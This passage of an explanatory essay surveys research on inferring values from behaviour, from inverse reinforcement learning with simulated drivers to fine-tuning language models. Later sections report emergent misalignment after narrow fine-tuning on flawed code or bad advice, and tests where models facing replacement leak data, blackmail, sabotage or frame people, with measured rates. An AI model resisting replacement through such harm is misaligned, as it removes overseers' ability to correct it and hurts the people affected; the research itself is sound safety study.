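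Oliveira and colleagues hope that later systems will keep learning as the culture around them changes. Such a system's values might continue to match its community's, but they would still depend on that community. If its neighbours stopped helping one another, it would gradually learn to stop helping too. By contrast, people who teach a child to be kind sometimes hope the child will stay kind in worse company.

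### Learning a group's prejudices

The method does not distinguish admirable behaviour from objectionable behaviour. Oliveira and colleagues warn that an AI system could learn stereotypes, prejudice and discrimination from a group where these are common. They point out that children can acquire racial biases by observing adults, and that AI systems have acquired biases from their training data.

Suppose players in the cooking game shared onions with chefs in green hats but ignored chefs in red hats. If hat colour were one of the numbers describing the game, the program would find that people visited the bridge more often when the other chef wore green. The same correction that taught it to share would then raise the reward for helping chefs in green hats. An engineer could spot the problem by looking at the weight on hat colour. If hat colour were not one of those numbers but chefs in red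 hats always stood near the door, the bias might show up as a preference about positions, which would be harder to recognize.

Oliveira and colleagues suggest filtering what the system learns from and monitoring what it does, to block discriminatory or illegal behaviour. They also worry that someone could use the method to make an AI system mimic a person's cultural identity and win their trust. Filters might help with both problems, but somebody has to decide what to block, and they can't decide that from the observed behaviour alone. If a community discriminates against people who wear red hats, the system would see plenty of examples of that discrimination. The standard for rejecting those examples would have to come from the law, the designers, or people in the community who object.

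## Drivers' route choices and what behaviour cannot reveal

Oliveira and colleagues inferred how much their players cared about another chef's onion, but had no independent record of what the players cared about. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* avoids this problem by using simulated drivers. The researchers chose each driver's values, so they could compare them with the values their program inferred. The program reproduced every driver's routes but got some of their values wrong.

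### What a value means and how much it counts

The method first learns what each value means, in the form of a rule that scores any route on that value (value grounding). It then learns how much weight a particular agent gives each value (value system identification). The tasks are separate because two drivers may agree that sustainability means burning less fuel but disagree about how much it matters. The method relies on people agreeing about what each value means, so it would work poorly for fairness, for instance, if some people took it to mean balanced give and take and others an equal share of the work.

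The researchers illustrate the second task with a choice between two roads. The scores are negative because they represent time and fuel used up.

| Route | Efficiency (time) | Sustainability (fuel) | Total if efficiency counts double |
|---|---|---|---|
| City centre | −1.8 | −2.0 | −5.6 |
| Motorway | −2.1 | −1.2 | −5.4 |

This driver takes the motorway, although it is slower and she cares more about time than fuel, because it saves so much fuel. To predict her choice, the program has to know how far apart the routes are on each value as well as which is better. It therefore learns from pairs of routes that come with a number between 0 and 1:

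y = e^(score of first route) ÷ (e^(score of first route) + e^(score of second route))

Comparing two equally good routes gives 0.5. The city route gets 0.57 for efficiency and 0.31 for sustainability when compared with the motorway. A neural network adjusts its scoring rule until it produces matching numbers. The study calculated these numbers from the true scores, but the researchers suggest that real people could rate routes on a simple scale instead.

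For the second task, the program keeps these meanings fixed and adjusts only the weights. It uses maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, as the altruism study did.

### Right routes, wrong weights

The researchers tested the method on a network of 714 road segments adapted from a map of Shanghai. The simulated drivers valued sustainability, comfort and efficiency, and faster roads were less comfortable. After training on 7,000 comparisons for each value, the program ranked 1,000 random pairs of routes with 100 per cent accuracy with each of the ten sets of weights the researchers applied to the learned meanings. This was an easy test, because the program received each road's fuel use, discomfort and travel time as inputs, and each value depended on only one of them. In a second simulation, about firefighters, the meaning of "professionalism" depended on circumstances such as how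 fierce the fire was, and accuracy was still above 98 per cent.

Recovering the drivers' weights was harder. The table shows five of the ten kinds of driver, with weights in the order sustainability, comfort, efficiency.

| True weights | Learned weights | Random pairs of routes ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 0 | 0.01, 0.98, 0.01 | 99.8% |
| 0, 0, 1 | 0.01, 0.01, 0.98 | 99.2% |
| 0, 0.67, 0.33 | 0.13, 0.70, 0.18 | 98.3% |
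| 0.67, 0.33, 0 | 0.54, 0.32, 0.14 | 97.8% |
| 0, 0.33, 0.67 | 0.15, 0.41, 0.45 | 95.0% |

The last driver cared nothing about fuel, but the program gave fuel a weight of 0.15. The researchers explain that saving fuel and saving time tend to go together on this network. Over the same distance, a primary road takes 12 units of fuel and 14 of time, while a residential street takes 20 and 67. A driver who wants to save fuel and one who wants to save time will both choose the primary road. A choice helps to separate the two values only where they conflict. For example, a secondary road takes 9 units of fuel and 50 of time, so the driver saving fuel would prefer it to the primary road, but the driver saving time would not. The firefighters' two values conflicted more often, and the program recovered their weights to within about 0.002.

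More observation of the same drivers would not have helped, because the program already had each driver's complete policy, and the routes it learned matched the driver's exactly, apart from ties. The mistake would matter if the network changed. If a new road were as comfortable as the old one but saved 10 units of time and used 40 more units of fuel, the last driver in the table would take it. A machine with the learned weights would gain 0.45 × 10 = 4.5 from the time saved and lose 0.15 × 40 = 6 from the extra fuel, so it would stay on the old road.

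These drivers were also easier to study than people. Each always chose the best route by her own values and combined those values by simple addition. The researchers say they have not yet tried the method on real data about sequences of decisions.

### Train travellers in Switzerland

Real choices make it harder to separate what a value means from how much weight a person gives it. In *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2025) used a survey in which 388 Swiss train travellers each chose between two routes nine times. Their program learned one shared meaning for each of three values (saving time, saving money and comfort) and sorted the travellers into three groups with different weights. One set of weights for everybody matched 80.7 per cent of the choices, while three sets matched 84.5 per cent. About 262 travellers were in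 the group that cared mainly about comfort, 88 in the group for time and 38 in the group for money.

The single set of weights put 99 per cent on comfort, but this may reflect the method more than what the Swiss travellers valued. Comfort meant fewer changes and more frequent trains. In 28 per cent of cases neither route was better on both counts, and the researchers let the program decide which was more comfortable. They suspect that this allowed the program to fit the travellers' choices by adjusting what comfort meant.

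The weights do not explain the choices either. Business travellers were more than twice as common in the time group as in the whole sample. Some of them may value time highly, but others may take the fast train only because their employer pays for the ticket.

### Choices that reveal nothing

Some choices reveal nothing about how much weight a driver gives to speed relative to safety. Suppose route A scores 0.9 on speed and 0.8 on safety, and route B scores 0.5 and 0.4. A is better by 0.4 on both, so if the weights add up to 1, its weighted total is exactly 0.4 higher whatever the weights are. A driver who always takes A might therefore care almost entirely about speed or almost entirely about safety.

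A second pair is more useful. Route C scores 0.9 on speed and 0.3 on safety, while D scores 0.4 and 0.9.

| Weight on speed, safety | Total for C | Total for D | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 0.2 | 0.72 + 0.06 = 0.78 | 0.32 + 0.18 = 0.50 | C |
| 0.2, 0.8 | 0.18 + 0.24 = 0.42 | 0.08 + 0.72 = 0.80 | D |

A driver who picks C must put a weight of more than 0.55 on speed. Further choices can narrow the range. If she prefers C to a route that scores 0.7 and 0.8, her weight on speed is above 0.71, and if she then prefers a route that scores 0.8 and 0.9 to C, it is below 0.86. A program that chose which routes to offer her would therefore learn her weights much faster than one that watched her drive to work. The Shanghai researchers' plans include this kind of active learning.

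The calculation works because it assumes that she cares only about speed and safety, that the scores are right, and that she never makes a mistake.

### Many rewards for one policy

Without such assumptions, the number of possible explanations is unlimited. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, trace the problem to control theory in the 1960s and describe how Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell dealt with it in 2000, in one of the first papers on inverse reinforcement learning. Ng and Russell identified all the reward functions that would make an observed policy optimal. A reward of zero for everything always qualifies, because then no action is worse than any other. To choose among the rest, they took the reward function under which the observed policy beat the alternatives by the widest margin. This is a sensible rule, but the preference for wide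 margins comes from the programmer and has no support in the driver's behaviour.

Some of the ambiguity is harmless. Doubling every route's total, or adding the same constant to each, doesn't change how the driver ranks the routes. It also doesn't matter much which reward function a machine learns if it will only repeat what it saw on the same roads. But Cao and colleagues point out that people usually want to know how an agent will behave when its surroundings change, and two reward functions that predicted the same behaviour before the change can predict different behaviour after it.

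### Mistakes and weak preferences

People also choose badly now and then. The usual way to allow for this is a noisy-choice formula, which resembles the altruism study's rule for paths but adds a term for the amount of noise:

probability of action a = e^(Q(a)/λ) ÷ the sum of e^(Q(b)/λ) over every available action b

Here *Q(a)* is the reward for the action plus the discounted value of what it leads to, and λ is the noise. The agent nearly always picks the best action when λ is close to zero and picks almost at random when λ is large.

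The formula depends only on *Q* divided by λ, so a careless driver with a strong preference can have the same choice probabilities as a careful driver with a weak one. The table gives each of four drivers' chance of choosing C over D.

| | Careful driver (λ = 0.06) | Careless driver (λ = 0.28) |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of 0.8 on speed (C leads by 0.28) | 99% | 73% |
| Weight of 0.6 on speed (C leads by 0.06) | 73% | 55% |

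A driver who picks C 73 per cent of the time may care a lot about speed but often misread the map, or may read the map well but have only a slight preference for speed.

The pair A and B helps here because A leads by 0.4 for every driver. Careful drivers choose A 99.9 per cent of the time and careless ones 81 per cent, so an observer can measure a driver's carelessness from her choices between A and B, then use the result to work out her weights from her choices between C and D. This works only if she is equally careless in both choices and her mistakes are random. If the signs for D are especially confusing, her record on A and B will be a poor guide to her mistakes between C and D.

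### When a second setting gives a unique answer

Cao and colleagues assume that an agent follows the noisy-choice formula and that the observer knows both λ and the agent's exact policy. Even then, one setting is not enough. They prove that anyone can choose an arbitrary number *v* for each state and find a reward function that fits:

reward for action a in state s = λ × log(probability of a in s) + v(s) − discount × average v of the next state

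Each choice of *v* gives a reward function that produces exactly the same behaviour. This is because *n* states and *k* actions give *n* × *k* rewards to find, but the policy supplies only *n* × (*k* − 1) independent facts, since the probabilities in each state add up to 1. That leaves *n* numbers free. If each segment of the Shanghai network could have its own rewards, 714 numbers would be free. The program avoided most of this ambiguity because it was built on the assumption that every driver's reward was a weighted sum of three known values.

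The free numbers arise because an action may be attractive for its own sake or for what it leads to. Consider a driver who tends to take a coast road that ends at a café, when the alternative is an inland road that means nothing to her. Perhaps she likes the road, which would then be worth 1 to her. Or she may like the café, which would be worth 1.11, or 1 after a discount of 0.9. With λ at 1, the two explanations predict the following chances that she takes the coast road:

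| Situation | She likes the road | She likes the café |
|---|---|---|
| As usual | 73% | 73% |
| She cares less about the future (discount of 0.5) | 73% | 64% |
| The road no longer reaches the café | 73% | 50% |

Cao and colleagues prove that this works in general. If an observer sees agents with the same reward function act under two different discounts, or in two environments where actions lead to sufficiently different results, their behaviour determines the reward function except for a constant added to every reward. A deadline can also make this possible if the agent's options are varied enough. When the driver has no time left to reach the café, only the appeal of the road itself can affect her choice.

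The second setting must differ from the first in a way that separates the two explanations. If the coast road in another town also ended at an equally good café, both explanations would still fit. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a general condition for this failure. Certain adjustments to a reward function leave behaviour unchanged in a given setting. If one such adjustment for the first setting and another for the second produce the same new function, observers cannot tell that function from the original. Very similar settings also cause trouble, because small errors in estimating the policy become large errors in the inferred reward.

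The two settings may also involve two different people. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) considers pairs of experts who share a reward function but work in different environments. A shared reward function is more plausible for two pilots flying for the same airline than for two neighbours, who may want different things from a drive along the coast.

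### Demonstrators who err in unknown ways

Varied settings help because the observer knows how the agent gets from what it wants to what it does. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what happens without that knowledge. They describe a person as a combination of a reward function *R* and a planner *p*, which turns the reward function into a policy π and contains all the person's skill, bias and confusion:

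p(R) = π

An observer sees only π. For any policy and any reward function whatever, some planner connects the two. The proof takes one line, because a planner may simply ignore the reward function and output the observed policy. At least four explanations therefore fit the driver who picks C:

| What she wants | How she plans | Her choice |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly speed, and some safety | She picks the best route | C |
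| To be slow and in danger | She picks the worst route for her purposes | C |
| Nothing at all | She follows a fixed routine | C |
| To do whatever it is that she does | She picks what satisfies this wish at once | C |

Observing more varied journeys won't rule out the second explanation, because a driver whose wishes and judgment are both reversed behaves like the first driver on every road.

When several explanations fit the evidence, scientists normally prefer the simplest, a principle called Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. The reversed driver needs hardly any more code than the ordinary one, only two extra minus signs. The last two explanations in the table are among the shortest possible, since they need little more than a record of what the driver does. A realistic explanation would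 be longer because it would have to include her actual biases. For example, irrelevant numbers influence how much people will pay for things, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Occam's razor would therefore tend to favour the absurd explanations.

The two authors acknowledge a weaker part of their argument. They prove that the absurd explanations are simple, but only conjecture that every reasonable one is much more complicated. The length of a program also depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language in which the reasonable explanation was the shortest. The authors answer that such a language would be contrived.

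They conclude that a machine needs "normative assumptions", meaning assumptions about what people want or how they plan that observation alone can't supply. Even the modest assumption that people get what they want more often than they would by choosing at random rules out the driver who always picks the worst route. The machine would need further assumptions to rule out the driver who wants to do whatever she does.

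The noisy-choice formula is an assumption about planning, and Armstrong and Mindermann consider it too strong because many human errors are systematic. Unlike random mistakes, which tend to cancel out over many observations, systematic ones add up. If a driver underestimates the motorway queue every Friday, a program that relies on the formula will assign a higher probability each week to the idea that she enjoys sitting in traffic. Other researchers have written particular biases into the planner, such as short-sightedness or putting too much weight on the near future, and estimated a person's biases and preferences together. Armstrong and Mindermann also see promise in a method that starts from the formula and then adapts to an agent's systematic mistakes. Both approaches still require an initial assumption about what human mistakes look like.

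### Asking people what they want

A program could also ask the driver whether she likes the traffic. Questions have an advantage over observation because they can cover options a person never takes. If a driver always picks the first of three roads, her choices don't show how she ranks the other two. This is why the Shanghai researchers used comparisons to teach their program what each value meant. In the Swiss survey, people chose between trains they might never take.

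But answers need interpreting as well. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people's judgments of their own values change with the order of the questions, and that people are partly blind to their own biases. Speech is also behaviour, so their theorem applies to it too. A driver who says she hates traffic might love it and always say the opposite of what she means. Nobody would take that possibility seriously, but ruling it out requires assuming that people usually mean what they say. This assumption is a good one, and it makes questions useful, because an observer can ask the driver whether she wants the road or the café instead of waiting for the café to close.

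Armstrong and Mindermann note that their theorem also applies to human observers, yet people judge each other's wishes and mistakes all the time and often agree. They infer that people share assumptions about wishes and mistakes without having learned them from observation. If that is right, children need such assumptions before they can acquire values by watching their parents. A boy who sees his father miss the last bus and swear at it concludes that his father wanted to catch it. He could not have learned this from his father's movements alone, which also fit a man who wanted to walk home.

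## Language models trained on example answers

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are the largest current use of imitation. A developer first trains a network to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. The developer then trains it to reproduce example answers, a stage called supervised fine-tuning, and usually trains it further on ratings of answers. OpenAI's InstructGPT combined the last two stages in 2022, and many later models follow the same order.

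Since a language model works in words, it is easy to confuse what it says with what it values. Three things can differ:

- *Expressed values:* the opinions and preferences that appear in its answers.
- *Conduct:* what it does when it can act, for example by sending emails.
- *Inner aims:* whatever inside the model ranks outcomes and guides its choices, which would be its value system.

A model might praise honesty in an essay and still forge a signature when it controls an email account. The studies of fine-tuning mostly measure expressed values or conduct, and a model's inner aims must still be inferred.

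### Copying an answer token by token

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each point it gives every token in its vocabulary a score and turns the scores into probabilities. Fine-tuning on an example answer works like this:

1. The model receives the question and the part of the example answer that comes before some token.
2. The program looks up the probability the model gave to that token.
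3. It adjusts the network's weights to make the token more likely.
4. It does the same for every other token in the answer and for every other example, often going through the whole set several times.

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, write the quantity that this training reduces, the loss, as:

L = −𝔼[log π(y | x)]

*x* is the question, *y* is the example answer, *π(y | x)* is the probability that the model would write exactly that answer, and *𝔼* is the average over the examples. The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so the answer's loss is the sum of the tokens' losses.

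Suppose a school asks whether Maya is coming on the museum trip, and her family's reply begins with "Thanks". To simplify the arithmetic, the model has only three possible opening words, and the program adjusts their scores directly.

| Opening word | Probability before | Change in score | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thanks | 0.20 | +0.80 | 0.46 |
| Yes | 0.50 | −0.50 | 0.31 |
| No | 0.30 | −0.30 | 0.23 |

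The right word's score rises by 1 minus its probability, and every other word's score falls by that word's own probability. The loss for this token drops from −ln 0.20 = 1.61 to −ln 0.46 = 0.78. A real program takes much smaller steps and changes the scores indirectly, by changing the network's weights. The same weights also produce the model's answers to every other question, so training the model to thank the school may change how it writes to the bank.

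Training a language model on example answers is a form of behavioural cloning. The situation is the question plus the text written so far, and the action is the next token. Unlike a recording of someone loading a dishwasher, a written answer can include the writer's reasons for it.

### Learning from ratings

In the later stage, the model learns from judgments of whole answers. One common method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), has the model write its own answers, scores them with a reward model, and tries to maximize:

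average reward − β × distance from the model as it was before this stage

The distance measures how far the model's probabilities have moved, and β sets how large the penalty for that movement is. Direct preference optimization (DPO) needs no separate reward model. It trains on pairs of answers, making the chosen one more likely relative to the rejected one, with the earlier model's probabilities as a baseline. A variant called SimPO drops that baseline, and its corrections shrink once the chosen answer leads by a set margin.

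An example answer specifies every token, while a rating gives a single score to the whole answer. But ratings can teach a model what to avoid. A low score for a reply that describes Maya's rash discourages such replies, whereas an example reply just leaves the rash out.

### Which stage changes a model's opinions?

Bhatia and colleagues followed four base models through both stages, two from Meta's Llama 3 family and two from Alibaba's Qwen3 family. They measured the values each model expressed by asking it 550 questions on 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion, at intervals during training and collecting five answers to each question. Another language model, GPT-4o, classified each answer as supporting, opposing or neutral towards the topic. Two of the researchers checked 100 of these classifications and agreed with 92 per cent.

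The example answers changed the models quickly. One set of examples, WildChat, contains real conversations with GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model. When the smallest Llama model learned from it, the neutral share of its answers about immigration rose by 38 percentage points, and the change was nearly complete after 9 per cent of the training steps. With Alpaca, a set of machine-written examples, the neutral share rose by 1 point and the supportive share by 15. In both cases, the answers moved towards the most common stance in the examples. Of the relevant answers, 72.3 per cent in WildChat were neutral and 67 per cent in Alpaca were supportive. The makers of both sets wanted to teach models to follow instructions, not to hold particular opinions.

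The ratings stage usually changed less. After training on UltraFeedback, a popular set of rated answers, the supportive share changed by these amounts, in percentage points:

| Topic | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | +5 | +7 | +11 |
| Immigration | +11 | +2 | +18 |
| Climate change | +20 | +1 | +27 |

Bhatia and colleagues call these changes minimal, though one, a rise of 27 points, is nearly as large as the largest change they highlight from the first stage. They attribute the generally small changes to the ratings, where the chosen and rejected answers took much the same stance and differed mostly in length, tone or style.

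To test this explanation, they took 9,453 prompts from existing sets of rated answers and had a language model write two new answers to each, one supportive and one opposed. When the supportive answer was always marked as preferred, DPO raised the smallest Llama model's support for immigration by 53 points and SimPO raised it by 15. PPO left it unchanged, probably because it penalizes moving away from the earlier model. When the opposing answer was marked as preferred, DPO shifted the model only partway toward opposition.

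The opinions from the first stage therefore persisted after training on the examples ended, but little had happened to contradict them. Neutral answers also may not express neutral opinions. GPT-3.5 often declined to take sides, and a model that copied its answers may have learned to avoid a subject.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team found a similar pattern in behavior. In an informal 2026 post, *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*, the team compared two released Gemini models with versions that had gone through only the initial training and the training on example answers. Each released model scored much like its counterpart on tests that included ethical dilemmas, harmful requests and opportunities to cheat on a programming task. The team warns against assuming that this holds for other companies' models.

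### Insecure code and unrelated questions

Fine-tuning a language model on a narrow set of bad examples can change its answers on unrelated subjects. Betley and colleagues discovered this effect in 2025 and named it emergent misalignment. According to *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), Betley's team fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with Python programs, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming.

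According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect did not appear when the examples contained secure code, or when they contained insecure code that the request presented as educational. In the second control, the model still had to learn to write flawed programs, so if it had learned only the action, its other answers should have changed as much as they did in the main experiment. The main experiment differed in the kind of person who would give such an answer. Someone who gives a flawed program to a teacher who asked for one is being helpful, but someone who slips the same flaw into a customer's program is careless or malicious.

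The inference resembles how a girl works out a rule about litter from the scoldings she hears. Suppose a helpful assistant would put a security flaw into 1 in 100 answers to an ordinary request, and a malicious one into 50 in 100. Each flawed answer favours the malicious character by 50 to 1, and four together by more than 6 million to 1. If the request asks for a flawed program for a lesson, both characters would supply it, so the examples favour neither. Training rewards whatever makes the examples likely, so it rewards a malicious character when the flaws are unrequested, although the network does not carry out this calculation explicitly.

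Wang and colleagues at OpenAI extended the experiment to bad advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. For each field, they had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions with correct, subtly wrong and obviously wrong answers. They tested the fine-tuned models on 44 questions and counted an answer as misaligned if it showed an intent to harm or control people, or promoted something illegal or unethical. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Training on wrong advice led to misaligned answers in every field, while training on correct advice did not do so in any field. Subtly wrong answers had a slightly larger effect than obviously wrong ones.

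The effect does not depend on imitation. In another experiment, the reasoning model o3-mini wrote its own answers and received rewards for wrong ones, and it too became misaligned in many fields. It sometimes described itself in its written reasoning as a different character, such as a "bad boy".

Wang and colleagues also analyzed GPT-4o with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's activity into features. Out of 2.1 million features, they selected the 1,000 whose activity had risen most after training on bad advice, then strengthened each one to see what it did. The "toxic persona" feature, as they called it, had the strongest effect. Strengthening it made the ordinary GPT-4o give malicious answers, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) notes that the feature also responds to quotations from morally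 questionable characters in the initial training text.

These results support the idea that a model can infer a character from examples. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, has proposed a more general version called the persona selection model, in which training selects the assistant character that best fits all the examples. However, the experiments measured answers and the features that cause them, which doesn't show whether the model shares the character's aims. A novelist can use what she knows about murderers to write a murderer's lines without sharing their aims.

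### Other explanations

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* offers a different explanation, that narrow fine-tuning erodes a model's earlier safety training. If this were the only cause, a model without safety training should change little. Wang and colleagues tested a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had trained to answer every request. Before fine-tuning, it gave misaligned answers 7 per cent of the time, in a few narrow areas such as replies to vulnerable users. After fine-tuning on bad advice, it became about as broadly misaligned as the ordinary version did. Erosion of safety training may still contribute, but broad misalignment can occur without it.

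*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* accepts that harmful fine-tuning gives the assistant a darker character, and proposes that it may also make the model worse at representing different characters and keeping them distinct. The researchers tested this by asking models to answer questionnaires in the roles of various people.

The effect of narrow fine-tuning on bad examples is also uneven, whereas a single change of character should affect most answers. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's internal activity on particular questions before fine-tuning could be used to predict how aligned its answers to them would be afterwards. The effect therefore depends partly on what the model was like before it saw the bad examples.

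Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, asked where the dark characters come from. They searched a million web documents for those most closely connected with the harmful features and found many stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these documents did not reliably make models misaligned, but fine-tuning on machine-written questions and answers based on the same content did. A model may have to see villainy in the assistant's own answers before it affects the assistant, but the comparison doesn't settle this because the two sets of training text differed in who wrote them as well as in format.

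The new behaviour was also easy to reverse. About 200 harmless examples suppressed it in Wang and colleagues' model trained on insecure code. The model's original good behaviour had been no more stable, since a few thousand bad examples had displaced it.

Deleting bad examples before training may not keep a model from learning a bad habit, though. Google DeepMind's team reported in a follow-up post that Gemini often doubted that the year was 2026. Leaving out the examples that mentioned dates had almost no effect, but replacing their answers with another model's removed the habit. The team could not tell whether the remaining examples still implied a character with the habit or just contained milder versions of it.

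### Values that go out of date

In the doctoral thesis *Practical AI Value Alignment Using Stories*, Al Nahian (2023) also objects to imitation on the grounds that values change, which makes them hard to learn from demonstrations. For example, a model that learned manners from letters written in 1950 might address a married woman by her husband's name, and it would keep doing so even as customs changed, unless somebody retrained it.

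His alternative is to learn norms from stories and then use them to guide agents in other tasks. An earlier paper, *Learning Norms from Stories* (Frazier, Al Nahian and colleagues, 2019), gives further reasons for this approach. Demonstrations may teach little about situations they don't include, they take a long time to collect, and it is hard to demonstrate *not* doing something. A story can describe a boy pushing into a queue and make clear that he is wrong.

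Their stories came from *Goofus & Gallant*, an American children's comic strip in which Gallant always behaves properly and Goofus never does. The researchers took 1,387 sentences from strips published between 1995 and 2017, replaced the boys' names with pronouns, and trained a language model called BERT on half of them. BERT then classified 90.8 per cent of the other half correctly, compared with 61.4 per cent before this training and 81.8 per cent for 20 human volunteers.

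The training carried over less well to other stories. BERT judged 74.1 per cent of events correctly in *Plotto*, a 1928 book of plot ideas, and 65.0 per cent in summaries of science fiction. The *Plotto* figure overstates how well BERT did. A simpler network scored 73.7 per cent on the same book with answers that hardly correlated with the right ones (0.06, where 1 is perfect), presumably because most events had the same label. BERT's correlation on *Plotto* was 0.34, down from 0.82 on the comic strip.

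Al Nahian, Frazier and colleagues (2021), in *Training Value-Aligned Reinforcement Learning Agents Using a Normative Prior*, used this classifier to guide agents in three text games, and measured their conduct. In one design, they multiplied the reward for the task by the classifier's confidence that an action was acceptable. In another, they left the reward alone and adjusted the agent's score for each action just before it chose:

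new score = old score × (confidence that it is acceptable − confidence that it is not)

Suppose a post office clerk scores stamping a form at 3 and helping a customer at 2, and the differences in confidence are 0.2 and 0.5. Multiplying each score by its difference gives 0.6 for stamping and 1.0 for helping, so the clerk is more likely to help.

In a game about a bank robbery, an agent without the classifier learned to beat an informant and shoot the robbers, because that was quicker. Agents whose reward included the classifier's judgment almost always took the longer, peaceful route. But in the post office, the same agents hardly ever helped anyone, because helping earned no task reward and multiplying zero by the classifier's confidence still gives zero. The agent with adjusted scores helped far more often, but it earned only about 40 per cent of the highest task score. Its own reward did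 not include helping, so it would have had no reason to keep helping without the classifier.

The classifier also made strange mistakes. On average, it scored annoying one's teammates higher as acceptable than as unacceptable (0.345 to 0.218), but scored walking north higher as unacceptable (0.310 to 0.274). Its output depended on wording, and with one of three sets of descriptions, the agent in the robbery game mixed peaceful and violent actions. *The Goofus & Gallant Story Corpus for Practical Value Alignment* (2025) describes a later attempt to have models also name the social principle that an action follows or breaks.

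Al Nahian's objection also applies to stories, because they become dated too. *Goofus & Gallant* began in 1940, and the researchers used only recent strips because norms had changed. They also had to remove racist and misogynistic plots from *Plotto*. A classifier that has finished training is as fixed as a model that has finished copying letters, although replacing it may take less work than collecting new demonstrations of every task. The objection applies to any learner that stops learning, but one that keeps learning may follow its community into worse habits.

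### Examples with reasons

Developers have recently tested whether a model learns more from examples of good conduct when it also learns the reasons for that conduct. For their first experiment in *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a small Llama model on documents that explained preferences such as cream cheese over Brie. One copy's documents attributed these preferences to a liking for affordable things, and the other's to a liking for American things. The researchers then fine-tuned both copies on identical conversations that expressed the preferences. Afterward, the first copy preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, and the second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions.

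The conversations alone were consistent with either explanation, as was the driver's choice of the coast road. The documents supplied the assumption needed to choose between the two explanations. Training changed the expressed values, even on subjects the examples didn't cover.

The same researchers then tested how models behave. In their test, a model runs a company's email, discovers that the company may replace it, and can prevent this by doing harm, such as by leaking confidential data. The table shows how often two Qwen models did harm.

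| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Before the new training | 68% | 54% |
| Example conversations with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents explaining the values, then example conversations | 5% | 7% |

The examples were ordinary conversations with no emails to send, so the improvement carried over from conversations to actions. Documents or examples alone had much less effect than both together. But on the second model, examples with written reasoning did as well as the combination once there were far more of them.

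Li and colleagues also compared reasons with rules. They started with a document containing five rules and added either explanations or more detailed rules of the same total length. Both additions reduced harmful conduct. They differed more in how often a model twisted its own rules to justify doing harm:

| Document | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Five rules | 20% | 6% |
| Five rules with more detailed rules | 12% | 2% |
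| Five rules with explanations | 2% | 0% |

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, studied Anthropic's own model, Claude Sonnet 4. In fictional tests where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime, it misbehaved 22 per cent of the time. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an assistant refusing very similar temptations lowered the rate only to 15 per cent. When the assistant in the examples also explained its refusal in ethical terms, the rate fell to about 3 per cent.

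They then tried examples in which a user faces the dilemma and the assistant only gives advice. Training on 3 million tokens of these examples brought the rate down to about 1 per cent, whereas examples of the assistant resisting temptation needed about 85 million tokens. Each advice answer went through a final revision to fit Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of the character it intends Claude to have. Without that revision, the rate was 19 per cent. The revision may have improved more than the reasons in the answers, so the comparison doesn't show that reasons alone made the difference.

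Training on the test situations could also give a misleading picture of how a model behaves elsewhere. A later model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had a blackmail rate near zero after such training, but it misbehaved in situations very different from the tests much more often than later models whose training put more weight on reasons.

Kutasov and colleagues also tested whether the effect lasts by training models on documents about the constitution and then applying reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness. The improvement persisted and grew, but the later training encouraged the same behavior, so this was not a severe test.

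All these tests measured conduct in invented situations, and the model wrote its explanations for users to read. One result suggests a gap between what the model knows about its intended character and what it expresses as its own. After training on the documents, it gave different answers when researchers asked what Claude thinks than when they asked what the model itself thinks. The gap remained when they added good example answers, and it persisted in a later model, Claude Opus 4.5. In Grusec and Goodnow's terms, the model resembles a child who can repeat her parents' message accurately but has not fully accepted it.

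## Language models trained on the outputs of other models

Developers often train one language model, the student, on examples written by another, the teacher. This is called distillation. Usually they want to pass on a skill, such as solving maths problems, to a model that costs less to run. Because the teacher is a machine, researchers can give it a preference, have it write examples unrelated to that preference, and check whether the student picks up the preference anyway. Cloud, Le and colleagues reported in 2025 that it often does. They named the effect subliminal learning, and *Nature* published their study in April 2026 as *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*.

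### A liking for owls in lists of numbers

The main experiment has four steps:

1. The researchers tell a model that it loves owls. They do this in a system prompt, an instruction that the model receives before every request.
2. They ask this teacher to continue thousands of lists of numbers, and discard any reply that contains anything else.
3. They fine-tune a fresh copy of the same model, which never received the instruction, on the remaining replies.
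4. They ask this student questions such as what its favourite animal is.

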